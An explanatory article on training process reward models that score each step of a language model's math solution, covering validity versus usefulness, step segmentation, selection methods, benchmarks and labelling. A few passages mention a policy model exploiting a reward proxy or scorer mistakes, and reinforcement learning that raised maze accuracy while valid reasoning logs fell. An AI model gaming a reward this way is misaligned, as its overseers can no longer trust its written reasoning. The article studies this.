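# Training reward models to score reasoning steps for validity and usefulness

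## What a step-level reward model scores and how it is used

A process reward model is a language model adapted to score each step of another language model's written solution, usually to a mathematics problem. Depending on the model's training, the score indicates either whether the step is free of error or whether it makes a correct final answer more likely. Researchers use these scores to choose among finished solutions, to steer a solution while it is being written, and to train the model that writes the solutions.

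A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. Given a problem, it normally writes out its working before it answers. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides this into a query (the problem), a reasoning trace (the working) and an answer. For example, if adult tickets cost £8 and child tickets £5, the query might ask what 3 adults and 4 children pay. The trace might be "3 × 8 = 24", "4 × 5 = 20", "24 + 20 = 44", and the answer is £44. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls the model that writes the response the policy model, to distinguish it from the model that scores the response. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing the next action.

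The reasoning trace is worth scoring, even though the answer is much easier to check, because a right answer can rest on bad reasoning and a wrong one doesn't show where the reasoning failed. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) argues at length that accuracy on final answers offers little help in debugging the process that produced them, whereas an observer can inspect written steps.

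Let $p$ be the problem and $\tau = (\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_n)$ a trace of $n$ steps. An outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score, $r = R(p, \tau)$, usually an estimate of whether its final answer is correct. A process reward model scores each step given the steps before it, $r_i = R(p, \tau_{1:i-1}, \tau_i)$. If the ticket trace had begun "3 × 8 = 26" and ended at £46, a good outcome score would be low but wouldn't show where the error was, while good process scores would drop at the first step. According to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a main advantage of training on step labels is that the feedback specifies where the error is.

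### Cutting a trace into steps

A reasoning trace must be split into steps before a reward model can score them. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), which describes a method for checking traces with several models, reports that the vast majority of published work splits traces at every double newline (a blank line). This rule is easy to apply, but it makes the size of a step depend on how the policy model formats its output. The trace is split into a few very long steps if the model seldom leaves a blank line, or into fragments if it sets every equation apart.

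Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) met both problems when building *ProcessBench*, now a standard test for error detection. They replaced all line breaks with spaces, had a second language model reinsert paragraph breaks, and discarded any solution whose final answer changed in the process. Lightman and colleagues had earlier avoided the problem by training their policy model to write in a line-by-line format. In *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026), a language model decides only whether to place a step marker between two fragments of a fixed text, so it cannot alter the wording. *AdaptiveStep* (2025) describes dividing the text where the model's confidence in its next token falls.

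According to *TRACES* (2026), the literature has no agreed definition of a step. A step that is a long paragraph has more room for an error than one that is a single equation, and a reader cannot tell from its one score which sentence is wrong. "80% of steps correct" can therefore describe quite different solutions in two papers.

### The scoring layer

A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that carries information about that token and the text before it. The model's last layer normally converts this vector into a probability for each possible next token. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) followed the usual design and replaced this layer with a small scoring layer, made of two linear layers, that outputs a single number. They trained it at the last token of each step. The vector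 there reflects the problem and the prefix, meaning the solution up to and including that step, and nothing that comes later. One pass over a finished solution therefore yields all its step scores.

In the notation of Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, the score at step $t$ is

$$r_t = \sigma(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t})),$$

where $x$ is the problem, $s_{1:t}$ the prefix, $f_\theta$ the language model with its scoring layer, and $\sigma$ the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ so that $r_t$ comes close to a label $y_t$. With hard labels, which are 0 or 1, the usual loss is cross-entropy:

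$$-y_t \log r_t - (1 - y_t)\log(1 - r_t).$$

A step with label 1 and score 0.9 has a cross-entropy loss of 0.11 (using natural logarithms). At a score of 0.1 the loss is 2.30, so a confident mistake produces about twenty times the loss of a slightly low score. For soft labels, which are fractions, Zhang and colleagues used the squared error between the score and the label, $(r_t - y_t)^2$. If 5 of 8 attempts to finish the solution from this step succeed, the label is 0.625, and a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.076.

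In one variant, Lightman and colleagues kept the language model's ordinary output and trained the model to predict a single verdict token after each step. In another, called a generative process reward model, the model writes a critique of the step and then answers "yes" or "no". The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

The training labels determine what the score means. The same layer and loss can be used to detect errors or to predict success, depending on which the labels record. The labels may come from human checkers, from other language models, or from having a model finish the solution many times.

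### Validity and usefulness

Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria papers use to judge a step into four groups: groundedness, validity, coherence and utility. A step is grounded if it is faithful to the query, so "there are 4 adults" fails in the ticket problem. It is coherent if earlier steps supply what it needs, so "add 20 to 24" fails if no earlier step has produced the 20.

A step is valid if it contains no error. Lee and Hockenmaier find two versions of this criterion in use. In factual and commonsense reasoning, a valid step is one that the previous steps entail, or at least do not contradict. In mathematics, validity more often means that the calculation is right and the conclusion follows. The step "3 × 8 = 26" is invalid under either version. A validity label in mathematics usually also covers some of the first two criteria, groundedness and coherence. For example, the instructions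 for ProcessBench count a misread problem or a missing justification as an error.

A step has utility, or usefulness, if it helps reach the correct final answer. "24 is divisible by 6" is true and follows from the first line of the ticket trace, but it does not help reach £44. Lee and Hockenmaier find two versions of this criterion as well. If the correct solutions are known, one can check whether the step belongs to one of them. Otherwise, one can estimate the probability that a model starting from this prefix reaches the right answer. That probability is the prefix's value, and it depends on the policy model as well as the text. After a terse but correct step, the value may be 0.9 for a strong model and 0.2 for a weak one. Validity does not depend on which model continues the solution. A step can be valid without being useful, or useful without being valid.

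Papers seldom use these two words consistently, and much of the confusion in the field comes from the vocabulary.

| Name in papers | What it usually measures | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the step contains an error | Validity |
| Value | Probability of a correct answer from this prefix | Usefulness |
| Potential | The same probability, under another name | Usefulness |
| Progress | Place in a known solution, or change in value | Usefulness |
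| Redundancy | Lack of contribution by a valid step | Low usefulness |

The term "correctness" can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues describe a common labelling rule that counts a step as correct if any one of 8 completions from it reaches the right answer. Although called correctness, this label records usefulness. Zhang and colleagues would reserve "process reward model" for models that evaluate the current step and call models that predict future success "value models", but most of the literature calls both process reward models. Liu and colleagues describe two systems, BiRM and DuaShepherd, that have separate outputs for a step's correctness and its potential.

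Progress is the change in value from before a step to after it. If a model would succeed from the prefix half the time before a step and three quarters of the time after it, the value after the step is 0.75 and the progress is 0.25. A step that only restates an easy problem can have a high value but make no progress. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) defines progress this way, using the technical term "advantage", and specifies that the probabilities should come from a model other than the policy model.

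A higher redundancy score means a less useful step, and papers define redundancy only for valid steps. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) derives both validity and redundancy from one classifier, which has a "positive" class and a "neutral" class for steps that are valid but do not help. Validity is the sum of the two probabilities, and redundancy is the neutral probability. A step with 0.6 positive and 0.3 neutral thus has validity 0.9 and redundancy 0.3. With a prompt in *PRMBench* (2025), a language model instead gives the two scores separately, each from −1 to +1.

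### Three uses of step scores

In best-of-N selection, the policy model writes N complete solutions to the same problem and the reward model picks one. An outcome reward model already gives one score per solution. A process reward model gives a list, which somebody must boil down to a single number, commonly the product of the step scores, their minimum, or the last one. The choice can decide the result. Take three invented solutions, two of which arrive at the correct answer of 44:

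| Solution | Step scores | Answer | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 | 44 | **0.60** | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.60, 0.90, 0.95 | 46 | 0.51 | 0.60 | **0.95** |
| C | 0.80, 0.75, 0.80 | 44 | 0.48 | **0.75** | 0.80 |

The product selects A, the minimum selects C, and the last score selects B, which is wrong. Which rule makes sense depends on what the scores mean. Lightman and colleagues read each score as the probability that the step is correct, so they multiply the scores to get the probability that every step is correct. The product also shrinks with length, so three steps at 0.95 give 0.86 and ten give 0.60. Zhang and colleagues object that multiplication makes no sense when the scores are values, because the estimates depend on one another and the last one already accounts for the whole solution.

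A weighted version of best-of-N adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and selects the answer with the highest total. With the last-step scores, the total is 0.70 + 0.80 = 1.50 for 44 and 0.95 for 46, so this method selects 44, the correct answer.

Beam search applies the scores earlier, while the solutions are still incomplete. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024) describes the procedure for N candidates and a beam width of M. The policy model samples N first steps, the reward model scores them, and the search keeps the best N/M. The policy model then samples M next steps from each of these, which brings the number back to N, and the cycle repeats until the solutions end or reach a fixed limit. For example, if N = 4, M = 2 and the first steps score 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the search keeps the first two and samples two continuations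 of each. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) uses a typical configuration, with four candidate next steps per beam and a maximum of 20 steps.

If pruning removes the candidate with 0.5 and it was the only one on its way to the right answer, no later score can bring it back. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses this failure for a search that ranks partial solutions by the policy model's own probabilities, but pruning is just as irreversible when a reward model does the ranking. Lookahead search is one attempted remedy. The policy model writes up to k further steps from each candidate, and the search uses the score at the end of those steps as the candidate's score. This takes more computation but gives a better estimate of the candidate's usefulness.

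In reinforcement learning, the scores serve as rewards for training the policy model, which writes the solutions. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that highly rewarded text becomes more probable. With an outcome reward, a four-step solution that goes wrong at the third step may receive a single 0, which penalizes the two good steps as much as the bad one. Step scores of, say, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 penalize the third step most. The drawback is that the policy model also adapts to the scorer's mistakes, whereas best-of-N and beam search leave the policy model unchanged.

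### Two standard tests

Best-of-N accuracy measures how often a reward model selects a solution with the correct final answer. For each problem in a test set, the policy model samples N solutions, the reward model picks one, and a program compares its final answer with the reference. If there are ten problems with eight solutions each, and the selected answer is correct for six problems, the best-of-8 accuracy is 60%. Zhang and colleagues report two other figures alongside it: the accuracy of a majority vote over the eight answers, and the share of problems for which at least one of the eight is correct. The second figure is the highest accuracy any reward model could reach, so if two of the ten problems have no correct answer among their eight, the limit is 80%.

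Because the test grades only final answers, a solution with an error in the middle still counts as a success if its final answer is correct. The test therefore measures usefulness more than validity. Its results also depend on the policy model that generated the candidate solutions, so results from different policy models are not comparable.

First-error detection is more about validity than usefulness. ProcessBench consists of 3,400 solutions to math problems, from grade-school to Olympiad level, in which human experts marked the first wrong step, if any. The model must give the index of that step, counting from 0, or −1 if every step is correct. Only the first error counts because the status of later steps is debatable. For example, if a solution says "3 × 8 = 26" and then "26 + 20 = 46", the second step adds correctly but starts from a wrong number.

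A process reward model scores each step but doesn't output the index of the first error, so the tester needs a threshold to find it. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses 0.5. The first step that scores below 0.5 is the predicted error, and a solution with no such step passes as correct. Numbering steps from 0, scores of 0.96, 0.88, 0.31 and 0.64 give a prediction of 2, the third step. If the experts marked step 1, the prediction is wrong and gets no partial credit for being close.

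The headline figure, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on flawed solutions and one on flawless ones:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

F1 here is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions, $a$, and its accuracy on flawless ones, $b$, whereas elsewhere in machine learning it usually combines precision and recall. Suppose a model finds the exact location of the first error in 20 of 50 flawed solutions and accepts 45 of 50 flawless ones. Then $a = 0.4$, $b = 0.9$, and F1 is 0.72/1.3, or about 55%, while the ordinary average is 65%. The harmonic mean is used because it stays close to the lower of the two figures. A model that accepts every solution would average 50% on these hundred solutions but have an F1 of zero.

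## How a step can be useful but invalid

The invented example of simplifying 16/64 shows how a step's validity can differ from its usefulness. Without help, the policy model reaches 1/4 in 6 of 8 tries. The table lists four possible first steps, and the same model completes the solution eight times from each one.

| First step | Valid? | Correct answers in 8 tries | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
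| A. "Divide both numbers by 16: 16/64 = 1/4." | Yes | 8 | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| B. "Both numbers are even." | Yes | 6 | 0.75 | 0 |
| C. "Cancel the sixes: 16/64 = 1/4." | No | 8 | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| D. "16/64 = 1/3." | No | 2 | 0.25 | −0.50 |

Progress here is the change from 0.75, the value before any step. The table presents the results of eight tries as exact probabilities, although they are only rough estimates.

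Step C is invalid because it crosses out the sixes as if they were factors, when they are only digits. Crossing out the twos in 12/24 in the same way gives 1/4, but the answer is 1/2. Still, step C, like step A, gives the correct answer of 1/4, so the model only has to report it. After step D, the model usually gets the wrong answer, though in two of the eight tries it rechecks the division and recovers. Step B is true but neither helps nor hurts. A good validity score would be high for A and B and low for C and D, while a good usefulness score would be equally high for A and C.

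### Ways the two criteria separate

Step C reaches a true conclusion by a bad inference. Such steps are easiest to study where a program can check the reasoning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on iGSM, a collection of computer-generated grade-school word problems. The generator records which quantities each step should use. In one sample problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A step that counts a manatee's organs has to add the number of glands per manatee. If it adds the number of manatees per marsh instead, the total is the same because both numbers are 21, but the step is invalid.

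The main model in this study was trained only on valid traces of up to 15 operations. On problems with 23 operations, 750 of its 2,376 correct answers (31.6%) came with an invalid trace, compared with 0.5% at 15 operations. Of those 750 traces, 352 were too malformed for the checker to parse. Another 377 were well formed and had correct arithmetic, but contained a step that used the wrong quantities. In 234 of these 377, the step had the same kind of error as the manatee example and still produced the right value.

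Errors can also cancel. Suppose a solution says that half of 16 is 4 and half of 64 is 16, and concludes that 4/16 = 1/4. Both halves are too small by the same factor, so the fraction is still right. In the iGSM traces, a wrong value was more often eliminated when a later step multiplied it by zero (119 of the 377 cases). In 20 cases the wrong value affected the final answer, which matched the correct one by coincidence, and in 4 no later step used the wrong value. iGSM keeps only the remainder after dividing each result by 23, which makes zeros and coincidences more common than in ordinary arithmetic, so these proportions don't carry over to other problems.

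Stronger models on harder problems show a different mix of errors. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to difficult physics questions from three then-frontier models. They found 24 solutions with a correct answer and at least one false step. In 7 of them the error was a numerical or algebraic slip too small to affect the answer, and in 7 it was a side claim that the answer did not depend on. In 8 the model later corrected the error or abandoned the approach that contained it. Only the remaining 2 lacked a sound argument for their answer. One of these had to count the eigenvalues (characteristic numbers of a physical system) below 14. It wrongly treated two of them as equal, but the count was still right because their actual values, about 11.79 and 11.85, are both below 14.

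Repair also explains the two successes after step D. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false positive" for an invalid step that receives a high usefulness label because the model corrects it later. The label then partly measures how well the model catches its own mistakes. Human readers also find these cases awkward. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, exploratory reasoning was the largest source of disagreement among annotators. They settled on the rule that trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but making a false statement along the way is.

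Lee and Hockenmaier describe "shortcut reasoning", in which a model writes an invalid trace but gets the answer directly from the question. The question may have been in the training data, or, as Nwadike and colleagues point out, the model may have seen so many similar ones that it can complete a familiar pattern. A model that has memorized 16/64 = 1/4 might write 1/4 after almost any first step. Every step would then have a high value, though none helped. Measuring progress instead of value removes this effect, because a step can barely raise the chance of success of a model that would succeed anyway. It doesn't solve the problem with step C, which makes as much progress as step A.

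Valid steps can be useless because they restate the problem, like step B, or because they calculate something the question doesn't require. Puduppully and colleagues trained one model on traces that calculated every quantity in a problem, needed or not, and another on minimal traces. On problems with 15 operations, the first model computed an average of 2.45 unneeded quantities per solution, while the second computed almost none. When the researchers changed only a problem's question, the share of correct solutions with an unneeded quantity rose from 0.4% to 3.7% for the model trained on minimal traces, on problems with 20 operations. Most of the extra quantities were steps toward answering the original question.

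A valid step can also lower the value. Writing 16 = 2⁴ and 64 = 2⁶ is correct, but a weak model that mishandles exponents may succeed less often from that step than from the question alone, because it makes errors in the steps that follow. Xie, Xu and colleagues call a low label on a valid step a false negative.

### Why value depends on the model and validity does not

Validity is a function of the problem $x$ and the prefix $s_{1:t}$ alone, $c(x, s_{1:t}) \in \{0, 1\}$. Value also needs a policy model $\pi$ to write the rest of the solution, $y$, whose answer may or may not match the correct one, $a^*$:

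$$V^{\pi}(x, s_{1:t}) = \Pr_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,\, s_{1:t})}\left[\text{answer}(y) = a^*\right].$$

Only value depends on $\pi$, so only value can change when another model continues the solution. Validity still depends on the step's context. "Cancel the sixes" is invalid for 16/64 but would be valid for (1 × 6)/(6 × 4), where the sixes are factors.

A stronger policy model brings value closer to validity for valid steps but moves it further away for invalid ones, because the model is less likely to make a mistake after a valid step and more likely to recover from an invalid one. If a model always rechecked its work and always recovered, all four steps in the table would have a value of 1, including 16/64 = 1/3. There would be no false negatives, and every invalid step would be a false positive.

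Xie, Xu and colleagues tested how much the labels depend on the model that finishes the solutions. They had seven models continue from the same steps and compared the resulting labels with human judgements of validity. Agreement ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%. Two mathematics models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, tied for the highest agreement, and general-purpose models with 7 billion and 14 billion had the lowest. Greater size evidently did not close the gap with human judgements, though the models differed in mathematical specialization as well as size.

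### How common the mismatch is

Estimates of how often a correct answer comes with an invalid step vary widely. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues hired experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics to examine solutions from twelve open models released in 2024 or earlier. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and had another language model judge each step. The table shows both sets of solutions alongside the physics solutions.

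| Source and problems | Judge | Correct answers examined | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, GSM8K (grade school) | Human experts | 200 | 3.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues, MATH (competition) | Human experts | 500 | 18.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, OlympiadBench | Human experts | 500 | 32.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Omni-MATH (Olympiad) | Human experts | 500 | 51.8% |
| Xie, Zhao and colleagues, mathematics | Language model | 388 | 50.0% |
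| Yeadon and colleagues, physics | Physicists and language models | 154 | 15.6% |

In ProcessBench the rate rises with problem difficulty for every model, and no model has a notably higher rate than the others. The 51.8% on Omni-MATH needs careful interpretation because some of the flawed solutions may contain no false statement, only a missing justification. Zheng and colleagues also discarded about 30% of all solutions because too few experts agreed on them, and those solutions may well have differed from the rest.

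The 15.6% rate comes from much newer models, but it doesn't show that the problem has shrunk, because the subject is different and Yeadon and colleagues did not count an omitted proof as an error in itself. They also warn that labellers who know the reference answer may overlook subtle errors in solutions that reach it. The same could have happened in ProcessBench, whose experts could see reference solutions.

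The choice of measure can matter more than any of this. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) counts a correct answer as flawed if an automated reasoning score falls below 0.8. By that rule, three small models each had flawed reasoning in 44% to 63% of their correct answers on GSM8K. The experts found flawed reasoning in only 3.5% of correct answers to problems from the same collection. The solutions came from different sets of models, but a gap that wide probably has more to do with the threshold.

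Xie, Zhao and colleagues also counted individual steps. In the 388 solutions with correct answers, the judge marked 350 of 1,928 steps (18.2%) as wrong. In the solutions with incorrect answers, it marked 1,622 of 3,252 steps (49.9%) as right. The judge also accepted every step in 18 solutions with incorrect answers, which suggests that it missed some errors.

These percentages measure how often a step would get the wrong label if every step inherited the grade of the final answer. The 49.9% does not mean that half of those steps were valid but useless. A step's value is an average over many attempts, so a sound opening step may have had a high value even if the model made a mistake three steps later in one solution.

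Outside mathematics, *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) had human annotators judge whether a supplied text supported each step of a model's reasoning about it. Of the traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% reached the right answer. This is a share of flawed traces, whereas the percentages in the table are shares of traces with correct answers. *GRACE* also selected traces on which language-model judges had disagreed, so the percentage may differ for ordinary traces. An unsupported step may still be true, if the model drew on something it learned outside the text.

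### Training on corrupted traces

In the cases so far, the steps at least concern the right problem. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) removed even that connection. The study trained transformers, the usual kind of neural network behind language models, to find a path through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The models had about 380 million parameters and were trained from scratch, without previous training on language. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a reasoning trace and a correct path.

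The trace was a log of A*, a search algorithm. At each turn, A* explores the cell with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance remaining. Every entry in the log records an operation on a cell, so a program can replay the log and reject it at the first illegal operation. To train a second set of models, the researchers kept each maze with its own path but paired it with the log from a different maze. These models learned to write a well-formed log of a search through some other maze, followed by the correct path through the maze they were given.

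On mazes of the type used in training, the model trained with correct logs found a valid path 79.9% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the model trained with swapped logs and 10.0% for a model trained without logs. None of the swapped model's logs was valid for its maze. On a second, cave-like type of maze, the model trained with correct logs scored 56.2% and the one trained with swapped logs scored 89.1%. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when the researchers swapped only some of the logs, then rose again as they approached a complete swap. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistent traces matter more than correct ones.

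The models were also trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths. For the model trained on correct logs of cave-like mazes, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of valid logs, which are the model's written reasoning, fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

Puduppully and colleagues repeated the test on iGSM problems, which are arithmetic in templated English. They trained models of 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations, and the results were less favourable to irrelevant traces. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

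| Traces used in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 |
| Taken from another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 |

Traces from another problem worked no better than no trace. The 81.7% comes mostly from short problems, which the model could evidently solve directly from the question. On problems with 20 operations, its accuracy was close to the 15% or so that a program would get by always answering zero. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the longer problems require more sequential calculation, whereas the unfamiliar mazes only had a different layout on a grid of the same size.

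Scrambling the tokens of the opening sentences and leaving the remaining sentences intact had a different effect. None of the resulting model's traces could pass the checker, yet at exactly 15 operations its accuracy was three times that of the model without traces. The scrambled block still contained the right names and numbers, and the model could apparently use them. Traces can therefore be both useful and invalid even when their content matters.

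These experiments show that a step can be useful without being valid, but not that the meaning of a natural-language step is irrelevant. The models were small, and each learned one rigid format from scratch, so a model could learn to write a log about the wrong maze without the log's content harming its answer. In the formula above, such a log has a high value for a $\pi$ trained to write it, but its value may differ for any other model. Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that traces need not have a meaning people can interpret, and accept that some may.

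Evidence from ordinary language comes from Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They started with a pretrained model of 32 billion parameters and trained it further on 4,618 long solutions to mathematics problems, which raised its average accuracy on four benchmarks from 56.7% to 66.3%. They then repeated the training with damaged solutions:

| Change to the training solutions | Average accuracy |
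|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| All final answers wrong | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| All steps in random order | 56.1% |
| All steps of the preliminary reasoning deleted | 49.5% |

A model that can already do arithmetic seems able to learn how to organize a long solution from examples full of incorrect sums, as long as the steps come in a sensible order. However, training on examples with random digits throughout destroyed its accuracy. The errors were in the training examples, and the benchmarks graded only final answers. A model trained on incorrect sums may still write correct ones, so the results don't show how much an invalid step harms the solution it appears in.

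## Labelling steps for validity

Models can learn to reach right answers from traces full of arithmetic errors, so the need for right answers does not by itself justify scoring validity. Zhang and colleagues argue that a verdict on a step should be deterministic, so it should not depend on which model continues the solution, as value does. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) add in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that usefulness labels can penalize a sound step for a later mistake.

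People who rely on the reasoning also need it to be sound. Lightman and colleagues consider training on steps inherently safer than training on answers, because it directly rewards reasoning that humans endorse. A right answer is only a proxy for good reasoning, and a model may learn to exploit the proxy. They also expect that many problems in more complex domains will have no easily checked answer, so only the reasoning can be judged. In mathematics, their step-trained reward model also picked right answers more often than one trained on outcomes, but they did not know whether that would hold in other domains. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, want formal proofs because they provide evidence that people can check, which a neural network's score does not.

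All of this depends on reliable labels. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the central challenge for process reward models is getting such labels without exhaustive human annotation.

### Human labels

Lightman and colleagues released the PRM800K dataset in 2023. It contains about 800,000 human labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. They could see the correct final answer but no reference solution. Seeing a reference solution might have biased them toward one route.

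In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, labellers judged several alternatives for each next step and could write their own if all were bad. This was slow, and solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that led nowhere. In the second phase, labellers received complete solutions and stopped at the first step they rated negative. The researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from their current reward model, because the model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. They retrained the reward model between the ten rounds of labelling. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions in a similar way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random.

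As a side effect of this selection, only 14.2% of the labelled solutions were correct, although 73.1% of the steps were. Labellers therefore saw few solutions that reach the right answer through a bad step, which are the cases where validity and usefulness differ.

To qualify for the second phase, a labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. Hidden test questions in every round then identified labellers whose work had got worse. Pisano and Navigli (2026) conclude in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* that up to 25% of the labels may be wrong. This estimate is pessimistic, because 75% was the minimum for admission, not the average. Still, careful labellers disagree about some steps, as the 30% of solutions discarded from ProcessBench showed.

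The labelling instructions define a neutral step as one that is appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contains only calculations that are easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress toward the solution. Every other step is negative, so a true statement that skips a hard calculation counts as negative. The paper's main text describes neutral more loosely, as a label for ambiguous steps, including subtly misleading ones.

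A positive label requires both validity and usefulness. Most reward models need two classes, so the training target depends on which class the neutral steps are put in. The table applies the labelling instructions to four possible first steps for simplifying 16/64.

| First step | PRM800K label | Neutral merged with positive | Neutral merged with negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Divide both numbers by 16 | Positive | 1 | 1 |
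| B. "Both numbers are even" | Neutral | 1 | 0 |
| C. Cancel the sixes | Negative | 0 | 0 |
| D. "16/64 = 1/3" | Negative | 0 | 0 |

Counting neutral steps as positive gives a validity label. Counting them as negative gives a label for steps that are both valid and useful, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the step contains an error. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to predict all three classes so they could compare the options at test time. When the model chose among 1,860 solutions per problem by the product of their step scores, it picked a correct answer for 78.2% of problems with neutral counted as positive and 77.4% with neutral counted as negative. With the minimum step score, the figures were 77.6% and 77.8%. These differences are evidently too small for best-of-N accuracy to distinguish the two labels.

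First-error detection is more sensitive to the labels. Pisano and Navigli trained a regression model on the three labels as graded targets. Its average F1 on ProcessBench was 60.6%, against 56.5% for a model trained on the same data with neutral merged into positive. The gain came from stricter scoring. On OlympiadBench, the regression model located 48.4% of first errors, compared with 35.7% for the other model, but it accepted only 56.0% of flawless solutions, compared with 87.3%. The two models also had different loss functions, so the neutral labels may not explain the whole difference.

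### Why labelling stops at the first error

Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling each solution at its first error, partly to save labour and partly to compare step labels fairly with outcome labels. Step labels then give the same information as an outcome label when the solution is correct, and add only the location of the first mistake when it is incorrect.

The other reason is that the validity of steps after an error is debatable, which is also why ProcessBench counts only the first error. Suppose the ticket trace begins with a wrong product and contains no new mistakes after that. The table shows three ways to label it.

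| Step | Each step on its own | Stop at the first error | Does the prefix contain an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 8 = 26 | Wrong | Wrong | Yes |
| 4 × 5 = 20 | Right | No label | Yes |
| 26 + 20 = 46 | Right | No label | Yes |

One labeller could reasonably accept the last step because its arithmetic is correct, and another could reasonably reject it because its claim about the tickets is false. The second step doesn't use the wrong product, so marking every step after an error as wrong would mislabel it. Zhang and colleagues removed all steps after the first error from their training data to avoid confusing the model. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the position of the first error as the label, and gives solutions without errors an extra position after the last step.

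Jia and colleagues get rid of the ambiguity by labelling prefixes instead of steps. Let $\tau_{:t}$ be the problem and the first $t$ steps, and let $y(\tau_{:t})$ be 1 if this text contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. Note that 1 is the bad label here. A longer prefix contains everything in a shorter one, so

$$y(\tau_{:t+1}) \ge y(\tau_{:t}), \qquad y(\tau) = \max_t\, y(\tau_{:t}).$$

The label changes at most once, from 0 to 1, at the first error. Every prefix has a definite label, but the labels after the first error give no information about the individual steps.

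Self-correction complicates this, because the prefix still contains the error after the model writes "wait, 3 × 8 is 24". Jia and colleagues propose representing the reasoning as a graph of claims, deleting the claims that the model has withdrawn, and judging what remains, so the error probability could fall after a correction. They did not test this extension.

### Judge labels

A language model can label steps if its prompt contains the problem, the steps and a definition of an error. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of such a definition in its step-checking prompt. A step is correct if it is "logically valid and mathematically sound", or if it is a general statement or transition with no reasoning in it. It is incorrect if it contains any error or flawed logic. Under this definition, steps A and B are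 correct and steps C and D are incorrect. Step C is risky because a judge that only checks whether 16/64 equals 1/4 will accept it.

Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose open model, judge 860,000 solutions, more than ten times as many as humans labelled for PRM800K. ProcessBench measures how reliable such judges are. The table gives the percentage of flawed solutions in which a judge located the first error, the percentage of flawless Omni-MATH solutions it accepted, and its average F1 over all four parts of the benchmark.

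| Judge | Errors located, GSM8K | Errors located, Omni-MATH | Flawless accepted, Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 88.9 | 74.8 | 91.7 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 62.8 | 36.6 | 90.9 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 49.8 | 19.0 | 96.3 | 45.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.4 | 32.0 | 0.8 | 5.1 |

The mathematics model was a worse judge than the general model of the same size, so skill at solving problems poorly predicts skill at checking them. The small Llama model rejected nearly every solution, whether correct or not. o1-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, was by far the best judge. All four models date from 2024, and current models should judge better.

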